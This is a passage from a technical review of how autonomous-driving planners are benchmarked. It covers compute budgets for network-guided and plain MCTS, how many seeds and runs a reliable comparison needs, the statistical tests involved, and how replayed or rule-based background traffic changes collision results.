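Peridis and colleagues report how long their network calls took on a desktop computer with a Ryzen 5 3600 processor and an RTX 3060 graphics card. Before each search, the program predicts action probabilities in one batch for all situations down to a fixed depth of the tree.

| Depth of the tree | Situations in the batch | Time | Share of the 250 ms decision step |
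|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 26 ms | 10% |
| 2 | 16 | 30 ms | 12% |
| 3 | 241 | 44 ms | 18% |
| 4 | 3,616 | 182 ms | 73% |

The program batches network predictions for situations up to depth 3, because the search rarely needs deeper ones. When it does, the program makes a separate network call, which takes another 26 milliseconds. An earlier version called the network separately for each situation and took nearly six seconds, about 133 times as long as the depth-3 batch. Both versions ran the same algorithm, so comparing their iteration counts would not show this difference in running time.

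The researchers give no time for an iteration without the network, so a comparison at equal time needs an assumption. Suppose an iteration takes c milliseconds in either search, and the guided search first spends 44 milliseconds on predictions. For N iterations,

unguided time = N · c

guided time = 44 + N · c

The unguided search, MCTS with nudging, can use those 44 milliseconds for 44 / c extra iterations. The table shows this calculation at 12,000 cars per hour, where the guided search had 10.4 collisions an hour with 100 iterations and the unguided search had 16.8.

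| Assumed time per iteration | Time for 100 guided iterations | Unguided iterations in that time | Guided collisions | Unguided collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 ms | 54 ms | 540 | 10.4 | 0 |
| 0.5 ms | 94 ms | 188 | 10.4 | about 10 |
| 2 ms | 244 ms | 122 | 10.4 | about 15 |

The two approximate values are linear interpolations between the results at 100 and 200 iterations. If each iteration takes 0.1 milliseconds, the ranking reverses. At 0.5 milliseconds, the two searches are level, and the guided search keeps its lead only if iterations are much slower.

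The same calculation changes the result for the network alone, which had 61 collisions at this flow. One prediction takes 26 milliseconds, long enough for the unguided search to run 260 iterations at 0.1 milliseconds each and bring its collisions below ten. In this program, the learned planner may therefore have saved no computing time compared with a search that drove much more safely.

Better code could give the guided search the advantage again. One prediction takes 26 milliseconds and 241 take only 44, so most of that time must be fixed overhead from calling the network. Peridis and colleagues attribute the overhead to combining Python for the network with C++ for the search, and expect an all-C++ version to be much faster. If it cut the 44 milliseconds to 18, adding 200 guided iterations at 0.1 milliseconds each would bring the total to 38 milliseconds. The unguided search could do 380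 iterations in that time and would probably still have a few collisions, while the guided search had none.

Programming can matter as much for learned planners. *An Open-Source Modular Benchmark for Diffusion-Based Motion Planning in Closed-Loop Autonomous Driving* (2026) tests a network that turns random noise into a driving path in several steps. Processing the scene takes 27.5 milliseconds, and each step takes 2.3 milliseconds. For ten steps, a program that processes the scene once takes about 50 milliseconds, which is within the 100-millisecond limit. Running the same network but reprocessing the scene at every step takes about 300 milliseconds.

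### Traffic does not wait

Most simulators stop the traffic while the planner computes. On a real road, a car at 28 m/s travels 7 metres during a 250-millisecond search, so the planner chooses an action for a situation that has already changed.

Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Time to Think*, studied this effect in games such as Pac-Man, where the ghosts keep moving while the program runs network-guided MCTS. They allowed 32 search iterations per frame and let the program choose between one and four frames of search. Until the search finished, the network alone chose the moves, taking about two milliseconds for each. The search accounted for these moves and planned from the situation in which its own action would take effect.

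A small additional network that learned when a longer search was worth the delay beat every fixed budget in all five games tested. In Pac-Man, Tetris and Snake, the average amount of search per frame was the same at every budget, so the advantage came from the timing of the search, not the amount.

This suggests that a driving planner should also search longer in some situations than in others, although we can't infer much from a game about how large the gain would be. It also shows that when delay counts, performance can fall with more iterations instead of levelling off, once the harm from waiting outweighs the benefit of a better decision.

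On a powerful H100 graphics processor, the game program ran at about nine frames per second. At that rate, the 2,000 iterations used by Hoel and colleagues would take almost seven seconds, but their truck makes a decision every 0.75 seconds. Their network and simulator are different, so their search could be much faster, but it would have to be about nine times faster to work in real time.

### Training is also a budget

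A learned planner's results depend on how much training it gets. The study *Are LLMs The Way Forward?* tested the learned planner DQN after 20,000 and 50,000 training steps in highway-env.

| Environment | Episodes without a collision, 20,000 / 50,000 steps | Speed score, 20,000 / 50,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Highway | 63% / 89% | 0.83 / 0.68 |
| Simplified highway used in training | 64% / 79% | 0.74 / 0.64 |
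| Merging | 62% / 73% | 0.77 / 0.74 |

A rival that finished 80 per cent of the highway episodes would be 17 percentage points above the first version and 9 below the second. The safer version was about 1.5 m/s slower, based on a speed score that runs from 0 at 20 m/s to 1 at 30 m/s. Some of that speed difference may be survivor bias. The researchers used only one training seed, and two points are too few to tell where the curve levels off. Fors and colleagues trained their learner for seven million steps, 140 times as many as in the longer run here.

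Training steps are no more comparable than search iterations. Hoel (2021), in *Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving using Reinforcement Learning*, lists the costs of several planners trained on a standard desktop computer:

| Planner | Training samples | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 2,000,000 | 12 hours |
| Network-guided MCTS | 100,000 | 120 hours |
| Rules evolved by a genetic algorithm | 400,000,000 | 72 hours |

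The guided search needed a twentieth of DQN's training samples but took ten times as long to train, because it ran a full search for every sample. It is the more efficient method if the samples come from real driving, but DQN is more efficient in a fast simulator. Hoel notes that the driving tasks differed and that training has no exact end point, so only the large differences are meaningful.

Learned planners also differ in how much they compute while driving. DQN runs its network once per decision. One of Hoel's versions, which also estimates how uncertain each decision is, runs 10 networks 32 times each, or 320 passes. That number of passes is closer to a guided search's than to plain DQN's.

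A comparison of total computation should also include the search that produces training data. In the lane-free test, the network learned from decisions that each took 1,000 search iterations. One simulated hour at the lowest flow involves roughly 380,000 decisions, so recording it would take about 380 million iterations.

### Who tuned the baseline?

For fairness, Hoel and colleagues gave plain MCTS the same parameter values as their guided search, including an exploration constant of 0.1. But the constant has a different effect in each formula, because the guided formula divides average results by their maximum, 20, to scale them to between 0 and 1, and the plain formula, as printed, omits this step.

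After 2,000 visits to a situation, the plain search gives an action tried once a bonus of 0.1 · √(ln 2,000), or 0.28, which is about 1 per cent of its range of possible results. The guided search gives an action with a network probability of 0.2 a bonus of 0.45, which is 45 per cent of its range. If the program used the formulas as printed, the plain search hardly ever returned to neglected actions. A better constant might have raised its 70 per cent success rate without any extra iterations.

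Han and colleagues tuned the constant and the number of rollouts for their full method, then compared it with simpler versions that also used 200 rollouts. Two cars with nine actions each have 81 joint actions, so plain MCTS could try each about 2.5 times before looking further ahead. A larger budget would probably have helped plain MCTS more than the full method. At 200 rollouts, plain MCTS scored slightly below a learned planner overall but had fewer collisions. The full method had 89 per cent fewer collisions than the learned planner.

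Giving planners the same parameter values is a poor way to make a comparison fair. Each planner should get the same number of tuning runs, on traffic not used in the final test and with the computing budget it will have in that test.

### Three ways to make a comparison equal

Running each version of a search for the same number of iterations is useful for measuring the effect of one change, such as adding information about the cars behind. The results do not depend on the computer, and others can repeat them exactly. The method works only if the change leaves the computation per iteration nearly the same, and it cannot be used for a learned planner that does not search.

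Giving each planner equal time on stated hardware comes closest to conditions in a car, where a planner must decide before a deadline. *S3TS* (2026), one of several recent studies outside driving that do this well, gives every method 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds, so the reader can see whether the ranking changes. The simple rule it tests finishes within microseconds and gains nothing from the extra time, and neither would a fixed driving network.

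*PrismPlan* (2026) compares six planners for robot arms on the same graphics card, with two seconds per problem and identical collision checks. The researchers verified that the two-second limit, not an internal iteration limit, ended every attempt. Without that check, a planner can look weak because it stopped before using all its time. The best planner solved 98.1 per cent of 800 problems, and two search planners solved 94.5 and 90.2 per cent.

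*Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compares a new planner with two rivals that sample many random plans and were given enough time to compute. The new planner took between 0.40 and 0.71 seconds per step on six learned simulators, while the rivals got about 0.70 seconds on all six. Over 720 paired episodes, the new planner's share of episodes with a safety violation differed from the two rivals' by 0.1 and 0.7 percentage points, well within the margin of error of about three points.

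Comparing planners at equal computing time is harder when their hardware differs, since a search may run on an ordinary processor and a network on a graphics card. *Mosaic* (2026) combines a rule-based driving planner with a learned one and reports computing time alongside collisions. The rule-based planner took 1.4 seconds per scenario, the learned one 1.7 and the combination 2.0. Each original planner caused 25 collisions, and the combination caused 16. With the combination's improved safety check, however, the rule-based planner alone caused 17 and the learned one 15, so the reduction came from the check rather than the extra planning.

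Extra computing time also helps a planner less when the planner is already good. *DriveZero* (2026) added a search over 8 to 64 candidate actions to a strong learned planner. The average score on a standard driving benchmark rose from 93.01 to 93.57 out of 100, and in one of six settings it did not change. The time might be better used to run a larger network. The self-driving company Waymo found in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) that sampling repeatedly from a small network can match a larger one, but that the larger network is more efficient beyond a certain amount of computing.

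A comparison at equal total computation counts training, tuning and the production of training data as well as driving. It is useful for deciding which method to develop with limited resources, and the result depends on how far the planner will drive. Hoel and colleagues trained their guided search for 250,000 steps with 2,000 iterations each, or 500 million iterations. Plain MCTS needed only about 12 million for the entire 100-episode exit test, so it used far less total computation if only that test is counted.

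When driving, the guided search reached the same success rate with 1,990 fewer iterations per decision. If every iteration takes the same amount of computation, these savings offset the computation used in training after about 250,000 decisions, or 52 hours of driving. A fleet of a thousand trucks would reach that number of decisions in about three minutes. For a planner meant for wide use, comparing methods at equal time per decision is therefore more informative, with the training computation reported alongside.

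## How many seeds and runs does a reliable comparison need?

Even with equal budgets, one planner can beat another by luck. If the same planner drives the same road twice under different seeds, it will usually have more collisions in one run than in the other. A gap between two planners means little unless it is clearly larger than this difference between runs. The number of runs needed depends on how much the results vary and how small a difference matters. It also depends on which parts of the experiment are repeated, because a simulated comparison has more than one source of randomness.

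### Training, traffic and search

Training, traffic and tree search can each have their own seed, but only changing the training seed produces a different network.

Repeating one of these does not measure the others. Suppose researchers train K networks and test each in M episodes. The typical error in the average success rate is

error = √( T² / K + E² / (K · M) )

where T is the standard deviation, or typical spread, between networks and E the standard deviation of a single episode. At a success rate of 80 per cent, E is 40 percentage points. If T is 8 points, one network tested in 1,000 episodes leaves an error of 8.1 points, while ten networks tested in 100 episodes each leave an error of 2.8. With a single network, even a million episodes would not bring the error below 8 points.

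Driving networks trained in the same way can differ widely in safety. In *Seeing Before Colliding*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) trained five such networks for MetaDrive, a simulator that generates its own roads and traffic. In the hardest setting, 31 per cent of test episodes were catastrophes, but for one network the share was 55 per cent. An episode counted as a catastrophe if its penalty points for unsafe driving exceeded four times the allowance. Each network drove only 20 episodes, so luck may explain part of this, but the researchers also traced the high share to that network's training, in which the weight on safety had barely grown.

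Peridis and colleagues averaged five runs for each setting of their lane-free test but describe only one trained network. Their figures show how that network's results vary with the traffic, but not how training it again would change them. The guided search has the same limitation because it relies on the same network.

The search's randomness is easiest to measure by freezing the simulation at one moment, repeating the search with a hundred different seeds, and counting how often it picks each action. In a full run, one different choice soon changes the traffic, so the effects of the search's randomness are hard to separate from those of the traffic.

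The cars within a run are not independent tests either, because they react to each other and one crash can lead to the next. Five runs at 5,400 cars per hour contain 27,000 cars but count statistically as a sample of five.

### One algorithm, two results

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained one learning algorithm ten times to make a simulated robot run, changing only the seed. They split the ten trainings into two groups of five, and the groups' averages looked as if they came from different algorithms. A standard test, averaged over the whole course of training, gave p = 0.0016, below the 0.05 threshold that researchers usually use for significance. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if there is no real difference.

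Ten trainings can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and the paper shows only one, so it proves that such a gap can happen but not how often. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) measured the frequency in *How Many Random Seeds?* by repeatedly drawing two random groups from 42 trainings of one algorithm and testing for a difference. With five trainings per group, Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming equal spreads, found a false difference slightly more often than the intended 5 per cent of the time. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed results, did so about 10 per cent of the time. So with a suitable test, comparing five seeds per group does not usually produce a false difference.

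A comparison with five seeds can easily miss a real difference. In the same paper, Colas and colleagues compared two versions of an algorithm that scored 3,523 and 4,905 on average over five trainings each. Welch's test gave p = 0.1. They calculated that a test of this size had a 51 per cent chance of missing a real difference as large as the one they saw. With ten trainings each, p fell to 0.0037.

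The power of a test is its chance of detecting a real difference, and researchers commonly aim for 80 per cent. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2019) measures power by simulating thousands of comparisons. The table shows the power of Welch's test for results that follow a bell curve.

| True difference | 5 seeds each | 10 | 20 | 30 |
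|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half a standard deviation | 9% | 19% | 34% | 48% |
| One standard deviation | 27% | 55% | 86% | 97% |
| Two standard deviations | 77% | 99% | about 100% | about 100% |

With five seeds, the test misses a difference of one standard deviation nearly three times out of four. A result of "no significant difference" with five seeds therefore does not show that two planners are equally good.

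Colas and colleagues recommend Welch's test because it was the most reliable when results did not follow a bell curve. Rank-based tests, a common choice for irregular data, sometimes gave far more false positives when the two algorithms' results had different shapes. Even with Welch's test, the false-positive rate reached about 10 per cent when one set of results was strongly skewed, as collision counts often are. Colas and colleagues advise requiring p below 0.01 in doubtful cases.

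Running more seeds does not remove differences caused by how an algorithm is coded. Henderson and colleagues ran three published implementations of the same algorithm with the same settings on the same task, and the average scores were 4,198, 2,771 and 1,573. A driving study can have the same problem if its researchers reimplement a rival planner.

### Five runs of the lane-free test

At 9,400 cars per hour and 100 iterations, the guided search of Peridis and colleagues had 6.4 collisions per run with a standard deviation of 1.52. The unguided search had 11 with a standard deviation of 5.52. Welch's test divides the difference by its uncertainty:

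t = (11 − 6.4) / √( 1.52² / 5 + 5.52² / 5 ) = 4.6 / 2.56 = 1.80

With large samples, a t of 1.96 would be enough for significance. Here the standard deviations are rough estimates from five runs, so the threshold is about 2.6. A t of 1.80 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.14, which means that if the two searches were equally safe, about one experiment in seven would show a gap at least this large.

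The number of runs per planner for 80 per cent power at the usual 5 per cent significance level is roughly

n = 7.85 · ( s₁² + s₂² ) / D²

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations and D is the difference to detect. The factor 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², in which 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. For the lane-free figures, the formula gives 7.85 · 32.8 / 21.2, or 12.2 runs. It treats the standard deviations as known, and allowing for the fact that they are estimates raises the answer to about 14.

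Even that number is very uncertain. If the counts roughly follow a bell curve, five runs with a standard deviation of 5.52 are compatible with a true standard deviation anywhere from 3.3 to 15.9, so the number of runs needed could be anywhere from 7 to nearly 100. Colas and colleagues recommend a pilot of at least 20 seeds because small pilots tend to underestimate the spread. In one of their examples, a pilot of five led researchers to plan for 7 seeds when they needed 17.

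It is also better to decide in advance what difference D would matter, such as half as many collisions, and plan for that. D should not come from the pilot, because a pilot can exaggerate it by chance.

Five runs are sometimes enough. At 5,400 cars per hour and 500 iterations, plain MCTS had 3, 3, 4, 4 and 5 collisions in its five runs, while MCTS with nudging had none (t = 10.2, p about 0.0005). The conclusion holds unless the repeated average of 3.8 is a copying error.

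### How traffic engineers choose the number of runs

Traffic engineers face the same problem when they simulate a new junction or ramp. They commonly make a few runs, calculate the standard deviation s, and then work out how many runs will bring the average within an acceptable margin E:

n = ( t · s / E )²

For 95 per cent confidence, t is 1.96 with many runs and larger with few, so they repeat the calculation until n stops changing. Peridis and colleagues would have needed about 27 runs to estimate the unguided search's 11 collisions to within 20 per cent, or 2.2 collisions. About 8 runs would have been enough for the guided search's 6.4 collisions.

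This formula gives the precision of a single average. Detecting a difference between two averages requires the previous formula. The number of runs needed also depends on the metric. In the lane-free test, average speed hardly varied between runs, so a handful of runs is enough to estimate it precisely, but that number would be far too few for collisions.

### Counting collisions

Collisions are rare, and the simplest model for their number is the Poisson distribution, which applies when events happen independently at a constant average rate. Its standard deviation is the square root of its mean, so the collision count would typically vary by about 10 between runs for a planner that averages 100 collisions per run, and by about 3 for one that averages 9.

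With this model, researchers can compare two totals directly. Over five runs each, the guided search had 32 collisions and the unguided search had 55, for a total of 87. If the two were equally safe, each collision would be equally likely to have come from either search. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 32 to 55 would then be about 0.02.

Welch's test gave a p-value of 0.14 for the same runs, which is much weaker evidence than the Poisson test appears to give. The Poisson test assumes that the variance of the counts equals their mean, and ignores the variance in the data. The unguided search's counts had a variance of 30.5, nearly three times their mean of 11. If they followed a Poisson distribution, five runs would vary this much only about one time in 40. Collision counts can vary more than a Poisson distribution allows because one crash can cause another, and because some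 runs have a more difficult mix of fast and slow cars. When they do, the Poisson test overstates the evidence.

*MOVER* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests a learned planner that uses camera images and gives extra attention to selected parts of a scene. The test used recorded street scenes and checked whether the planner's proposed path would hit another road user one, two or three seconds later. The full planner had 18 collisions in 15,357 checks, while two versions that spread their attention evenly had 29 and 31.

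Li and colleagues reported these reductions of 38 and 42 per cent as unresolved, with p-values of 0.14 and 0.09, although many papers would present them as a major gain in safety. They add that even these p-values are optimistic, because one bad path can count as a collision at several of the three times, and neighbouring checks come from the same scene. The test's power depends mainly on the number of collisions rather than on the 15,357 checks. Resolving a drop from 29 to 18 with 80 per cent power would take about three times as much test data, even if all collisions were independent.

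### Success rates

Many highway studies report the share of episodes that a planner finishes, and a percentage can hide how few episodes there were. In the densest traffic of its second test, *LA-RL* reports 80 per cent, which corresponds to 32 of 40 episodes. The usual textbook margin is

p ± 1.96 · √( p · (1 − p) / n )

and gives 68 to 92 per cent. Near 100 per cent this formula fails. For the same planner's 39 of 40 episodes in lighter traffic, it gives an upper limit of 102 per cent. The Wilson interval avoids this:

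( p + z²/2n ± z · √( p · (1 − p) / n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

with z = 1.96. It gives 65 to 90 per cent for 32 of 40 and 87 to nearly 100 per cent for 39 of 40.

Some of the differences between planners in dense traffic hold up, and others do not:

| Comparison | Episodes finished | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| LA-RL and Hybrid-Driving, five lanes at density 3 | 32 of 40 and 18 of 40 | 0.002 |
| LA-RL and Hybrid-Driving, five lanes at density 2.5 | 37 of 40 and 29 of 40 | 0.04 |
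| LORD trained with a collision text and with a safe-driving text, density 3 | 10 of 17 and 4 of 17 | 0.08 |

The p-values come from Fisher's exact test, which works with small samples. They account only for random variation between episodes. A different training seed could change any of these success rates, and running more episodes with the same seed would not reveal that effect.

The LORD version trained from video finished 14 of 17 episodes, or 82 per cent, slightly above LA-RL's 80 per cent. The confidence interval for its completion rate runs from 59 to 94 per cent, so the true rates of the two planners could differ by 20 points in either direction.

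For success rates, the number of episodes per planner is roughly

n = 7.85 · ( p₁ · (1 − p₁) + p₂ · (1 − p₂) ) / ( p₁ − p₂ )²

Telling 80 per cent from 90 takes about 200 episodes per planner. Telling 80 from 85 takes about 900.

### With three or five seeds

When training takes a lot of compute, researchers may have only three or five networks per method. They can then use a permutation test, which does not assume that the results follow a particular distribution. The test goes through every way of dividing the results between the two methods, and the p-value is the fraction of these divisions that give a gap at least as large as the observed one. With three networks per method there are 20 divisions, so if the researchers predicted the direction of the difference in advance, the smallest possible p-value is 1/20, or 0.05. Under the same condition, it is 1/56, or 0.018, with five networks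 against three, and 1/252, or 0.004, with five against five.

Tetteh and Fleming use this test and rightly state its limits, but one of their results is puzzling. In a racing simulator, they compared the safety of two versions of their planner, with three networks each, and got p = 0.30. They then raised one version to five networks and report p = 0.018, the smallest value possible with five networks against three. That value requires each of the five to be safer than all three networks of the other version. But p = 0.30 means that the first three overlapped in safety with the other version's networks, and adding two more can't remove that overlap. The paper mentions a recalibrated setting for the five, so the planner may have changed as well as the number of seeds.

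Researchers who add seeds after a disappointing result and stop as soon as p drops below 0.05 raise their risk of a false positive, because they test more than once. They should fix the number of seeds beforehand. With fewer than ten, they should also publish the result for each seed, since an average and a standard deviation can hide one network that performs very badly.

### Testing many cells

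The lane-free test compares the guided and unguided searches at seven budgets and three flows, which makes 21 comparisons. If the two searches performed equally well in every setting and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95²¹, or 66 per cent.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 21 tests, a result needs a p-value below 0.0024. A permutation test on five runs against five cannot produce a p-value that low, however large the difference. Tetteh and Fleming list eight comparisons, which would require p-values below 0.006, but their five-against-three tests cannot produce one below 0.018.

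Researchers can avoid most of this loss by choosing one main comparison in advance, such as collisions at the highest flow with equal computing time. They can also look at the pattern across cells. At 100 and 200 iterations, the guided search had fewer collisions than the unguided one at all three flows. In four of those six cells, the guided search had no collisions in five runs, while the unguided search had 120 collisions in the same four cells. Chance can't plausibly explain that difference, so the evidence that guidance helps at these iteration counts is strong, even though the cell with 6.4 and 11 collisions would not establish it alone.

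### Giving both planners the same traffic

Some traffic is harder than other traffic, and this adds noise to a comparison when each planner gets its own. Running both planners under the same traffic seeds removes part of that noise. The researcher subtracts one result from the other within each seed and tests whether the average difference is zero. The variance of the difference is

s₁² + s₂² − 2 · r · s₁ · s₂

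where r is the correlation between the two planners' results. If both do badly on the same seeds, r is close to 1 and most of the noise cancels. If r is zero, pairing gains nothing.

In a second test by Li and colleagues, the planner drove 220 simulated routes and its actions did affect the scene. They trained their method and a simpler version three times each, with matching training seeds and simulator conditions. The full method scored 0.36, 0.35 and 1.10 points higher on a 100-point scale, an average gain of 0.60. With only three pairs, the 95 per cent interval runs from −0.47 to 1.67, so the true gain could be zero. At the spreads they observed, about seven pairs would give 80 per cent power to detect a gain of 0.60. Without pairing, each method would need about 14 training runs.

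Pairing also helps when comparing success rates, because only the episodes in which one planner succeeds and the other fails help show which is better. Suppose planner A finishes 32 of 40 episodes and planner B finishes 26. If they drove in separate traffic, p would be about 0.2. In identical traffic, A might finish every episode that B does and six more, which gives a p-value of 0.03. If instead A alone finishes ten episodes and B alone finishes four, the totals are the same but p is 0.18. Readers cannot distinguish these two cases if a paper reports only the totals.

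Pairing helps less as the planners' actions change the traffic. In a short episode with one tested car, much of the outcome depends on where the other cars start, which is the same for both planners. In the lane-free test, where every car runs the planner, the two runs soon share little more than the order in which cars arrive and their desired speeds. Researchers should therefore measure r instead of assuming it. If r were 0.5 for the two lane-free searches, pairing would cut the runs needed from 14 to about 11.

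### When new seeds do not mean new traffic

A test on new traffic is valid only if the seeds produce traffic the planner has not seen. Tetteh and Fleming trained planners in MetaDrive and tested them under seeds 10,000 to 10,019, which they had not used in training. At first, the planners with and without their safety method each had catastrophes in about 40 per cent of episodes.

The cause was MetaDrive's default of 100 available scenarios. According to the paper, MetaDrive picks a scenario by dividing the seed by this number and taking the remainder, so seeds 10,000 to 10,019 became scenarios 0 to 19, which had been used in training. The researchers raised the number to 10,000 and reran the test. In medium traffic, catastrophes then occurred in 41 per cent of episodes without their method and 26 per cent with it.

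By the same rule, however, the correction should not have worked. Dividing 10,000 by 10,000 also leaves a remainder of 0, so the test seeds would still lead to scenarios 0 to 19. Either the program does not follow the rule as described in the paper, or the planners may again have seen some of the test scenarios in training. The change in results shows that the setting had some effect, but not that the new test traffic was unseen. The safest check is to record which scenario each episode loads and compare the training and test lists.

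### Runs needed for large, medium and small differences

The table assumes a 5 per cent significance level and 80 per cent power. Colas and colleagues round the numbers in its first row to 5–10, 20 and 100. These are numbers of separately trained networks for a learned planner and of traffic runs for a search-based planner. The collision rows give the total number of collisions the worse planner must have, so the amount of driving needed depends on how often it crashes. At 11 collisions per simulated hour, 47 collisions take a little over four simulated hours per planner and 141 take about 13.

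| What the test compares | Large difference | Medium difference | Small difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages, separate traffic | 2 standard deviations: 6 runs each | 1 standard deviation: 17 runs each | 0.5 standard deviations: 64 runs each |
| Averages, identical traffic with r = 0.5 | 2 standard deviations: 5 pairs | 1 standard deviation: 10 pairs | 0.5 standard deviations: 34 pairs |
| Collisions, if independent | 75% fewer: about 17 collisions | 50% fewer: about 47 | 20% fewer: about 350 |
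| Collisions, if their variance is three times the mean | 75% fewer: about 52 collisions | 50% fewer: about 141 | 20% fewer: about 1,060 |
| Success rates, separate traffic | 80% and 50%: 36 episodes each | 80% and 65%: 136 episodes each | 80% and 75%: about 1,090 episodes each |

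## How much do the other simulated drivers decide the result?

More seeds reduce random error, but they cannot correct for unrealistic background traffic, because every seed draws its drivers from the same model. Changing that model can more than halve a planner's collisions or reverse the ranking of two planners. Researchers use four kinds of background traffic: recorded cars, rule-based drivers, drivers learned from recordings, and copies of the tested planner.

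### Recorded traffic

In log replay, every other car repeats the movements it made in a recording, whatever the tested car does. This is realistic as long as the tested car drives like the car that made the recording. If the tested car goes slower, the car behind can run into it.

How soon the car behind hits a planner's car that drives slower than the recorded one depends on density. The gap behind a five-metre car is about 138 metres at 7 cars per kilometre of lane and 31 metres at 28. In nuPlan, a widely used test built from recorded drives, scenarios last 15 seconds, according to *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023). If both cars kept the same speed in the recording, the planner's car can average up to 9 m/s below that speed on the emptier lane, but only 2 m/s below it on the fuller one, without being hit from behind in those 15 seconds.

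Replay also prevents collisions that begin with another driver's reaction to the tested car. Recorded drivers don't speed up to close a gap on it or swerve away from it into a third car.

### The same scenes with and without reactions

In *AETHER*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how many collisions replay creates. Their simulator rebuilds recorded city drives in enough detail to test planners that work from camera images. Four learned planners each drove 55 scenes, with three seeds per scene, for up to 12 seconds. Each episode ran once with replay and once with reactive traffic, from the same starting state. Four episodes failed for technical reasons, leaving 656 pairs.

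In the reactive version, a recorded car follows its original path and speed until the tested car or another vehicle blocks it. It then brakes according to the IDM and later catches up with its recorded timetable. It never changes lanes.

A collision counts as the planner's fault unless its car is stationary (below 0.1 m/s) or a faster vehicle hits it from behind. The table gives the number of episodes with each kind of collision and the change per episode with its 95 per cent interval.

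| Planner | At fault: replay / reactive | Change | Not at fault: replay / reactive | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser | 28 / 32 | +0.03 (−0.05 to 0.12) | 50 / 1 | −0.30 (−0.42 to −0.19) |
| UniAD | 26 / 29 | +0.02 (−0.08 to 0.12) | 52 / 0 | −0.32 (−0.44 to −0.20) |
| GaussianFusion | 24 / 32 | +0.05 (−0.01 to 0.11) | 58 / 8 | −0.30 (−0.42 to −0.19) |
| VAD | 35 / 46 | +0.07 (−0.01 to 0.15) | 35 / 0 | −0.21 (−0.32 to −0.12) |
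| All | 113 / 139 | +0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10) | 195 / 9 | −0.28 (−0.38 to −0.20) |

Reactive traffic removed nearly all the collisions that were not the planner's fault. Under replay, 98 per cent of the not-at-fault collisions between vehicles were rear-end. Sudden braking caused few of them, since the tested car had braked harder than 4 m/s² in the two seconds before impact in only 6 per cent of cases. Typically, the tested car drove more slowly than the recording car had, and the vehicle behind kept its recorded speed and hit it.

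According to the abstract, replay inflates collision rates and undercounts the collisions the tested car causes. The intervals support only the first claim. At-fault collisions rose by 0.04 per episode in reactive traffic, but the overall interval and each planner's interval include zero. All four planners had slightly more at-fault collisions, but they drove the same scenes, so these are not four independent results. The paper's main text correctly describes the change as not significant.

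Even if the increase is real, the other drivers' reactions might not be the cause. The reactive version adds as many as six cars to keep at least five moving vehicles within 40 metres of the tested car, so the planner has more cars to hit. Any replay episode that a rear-end collision ended early also gave the planner less time to cause a collision itself.

The rule for fault is easy to apply, but it excuses the planner from some collisions it causes. The planner is not at fault if the tested car pulls out in front of a faster car, or stops in a moving lane for no reason, and is hit from behind. In reactive traffic the follower usually brakes in time, at up to 9 m/s² if necessary, and the mistake then doesn't appear in the collision count at all. Recording how hard the tested car makes others brake would reveal these mistakes.

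Rendering errors also make it harder to assign fault, because the simulated camera images get worse as the car strays from the recorded route. Li and colleagues therefore attribute an at-fault collision to the planner only if the car was still close enough to the route for its images to be reliable. In reactive traffic, 64 per cent of at-fault collisions met this condition.

The four planners ranked in the same order with both kinds of traffic, although planners next to each other in the ranking were too close to separate. However, when the researchers replaced the recorded cars with three IDM cars, the outcome switched between collision and no collision in 52 per cent of UniAD's episodes and 45 per cent of TransFuser's. Repeating a run without changing the traffic switched the outcome in only 5 to 6 per cent of episodes. The swap changed traffic density as well as driver behaviour, so it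 does not isolate the effect of the driver model. The researchers also did not test whether their reactive traffic drives like real traffic.

### Drivers that follow rules

IDM traffic avoids most of the rear-end collisions that occur with replayed traffic, because each car brakes for the car ahead. But *When Planners Meet Reality* (Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues, 2025) points out that the IDM cars in nuPlan ignore the next lane. They don't make room for a lane change or try to block it, and they brake too hard if the tested car moves in.

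The formula explains the hard braking. A normal IDM driver at 25 m/s has a desired gap of 39.5 metres. If a car at the same speed moves in 10 metres ahead, the formula gives a braking rate of more than 20 m/s², far above the physical limit of 8 m/s² that Hoel and colleagues set in their simulator. A human driver could just ease off the accelerator, because the gap is not shrinking.

How the other simulated drivers react rarely matters in light traffic, since most lane changes leave a long gap. In dense traffic, most leave a short gap. A planner that pushes in then avoids a collision because the cars behind slow down, and a test that measures only the planner's own car does not count the time they lose.

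MOBIL has a similar effect in highway simulators, because its safety test keeps the background cars from cutting in dangerously. As density rises, fewer gaps pass this test, so the cars change lanes less often and the traffic becomes more orderly and easier for the planner to predict.

IDM cars can also cause collisions. Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *nuPlan-R*, show one that keeps strictly to the middle of its lane at a junction and cuts across the tested car's path. Another always takes the right of way because it does not treat the tested car as something to react to. Pedestrians and cyclists in nuPlan do not react at all, even in its reactive mode. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) explains that their behaviour is often uncooperative and hard to model.

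Because nuPlan offers both replay and IDM traffic, many planners have scores in both. One of the strongest is PDM-Closed, a simple search-based planner. At each step it simulates 15 ways of following its lane at different target speeds, assuming that other cars keep their present speed, and picks the best-scoring option. On one standard set of scenarios, *MDG* (2025) lists PDM-Closed at 90.1 points out of 100 with replay and 91.6 with IDM traffic. Diffusion Planner, a learned planner, scores 89.2 and 82.9, so PDM-Closed's lead grows from 0.9 points with replay to 8.7 with IDM traffic.

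*CaRL* (2025) attributes such drops to training, since planners that imitate recorded drivers learn in traffic that does not react to them. Its own planner, trained by reinforcement learning, scored 91.3 with replayed traffic and 90.6 with IDM traffic.

### Drivers learned from recordings

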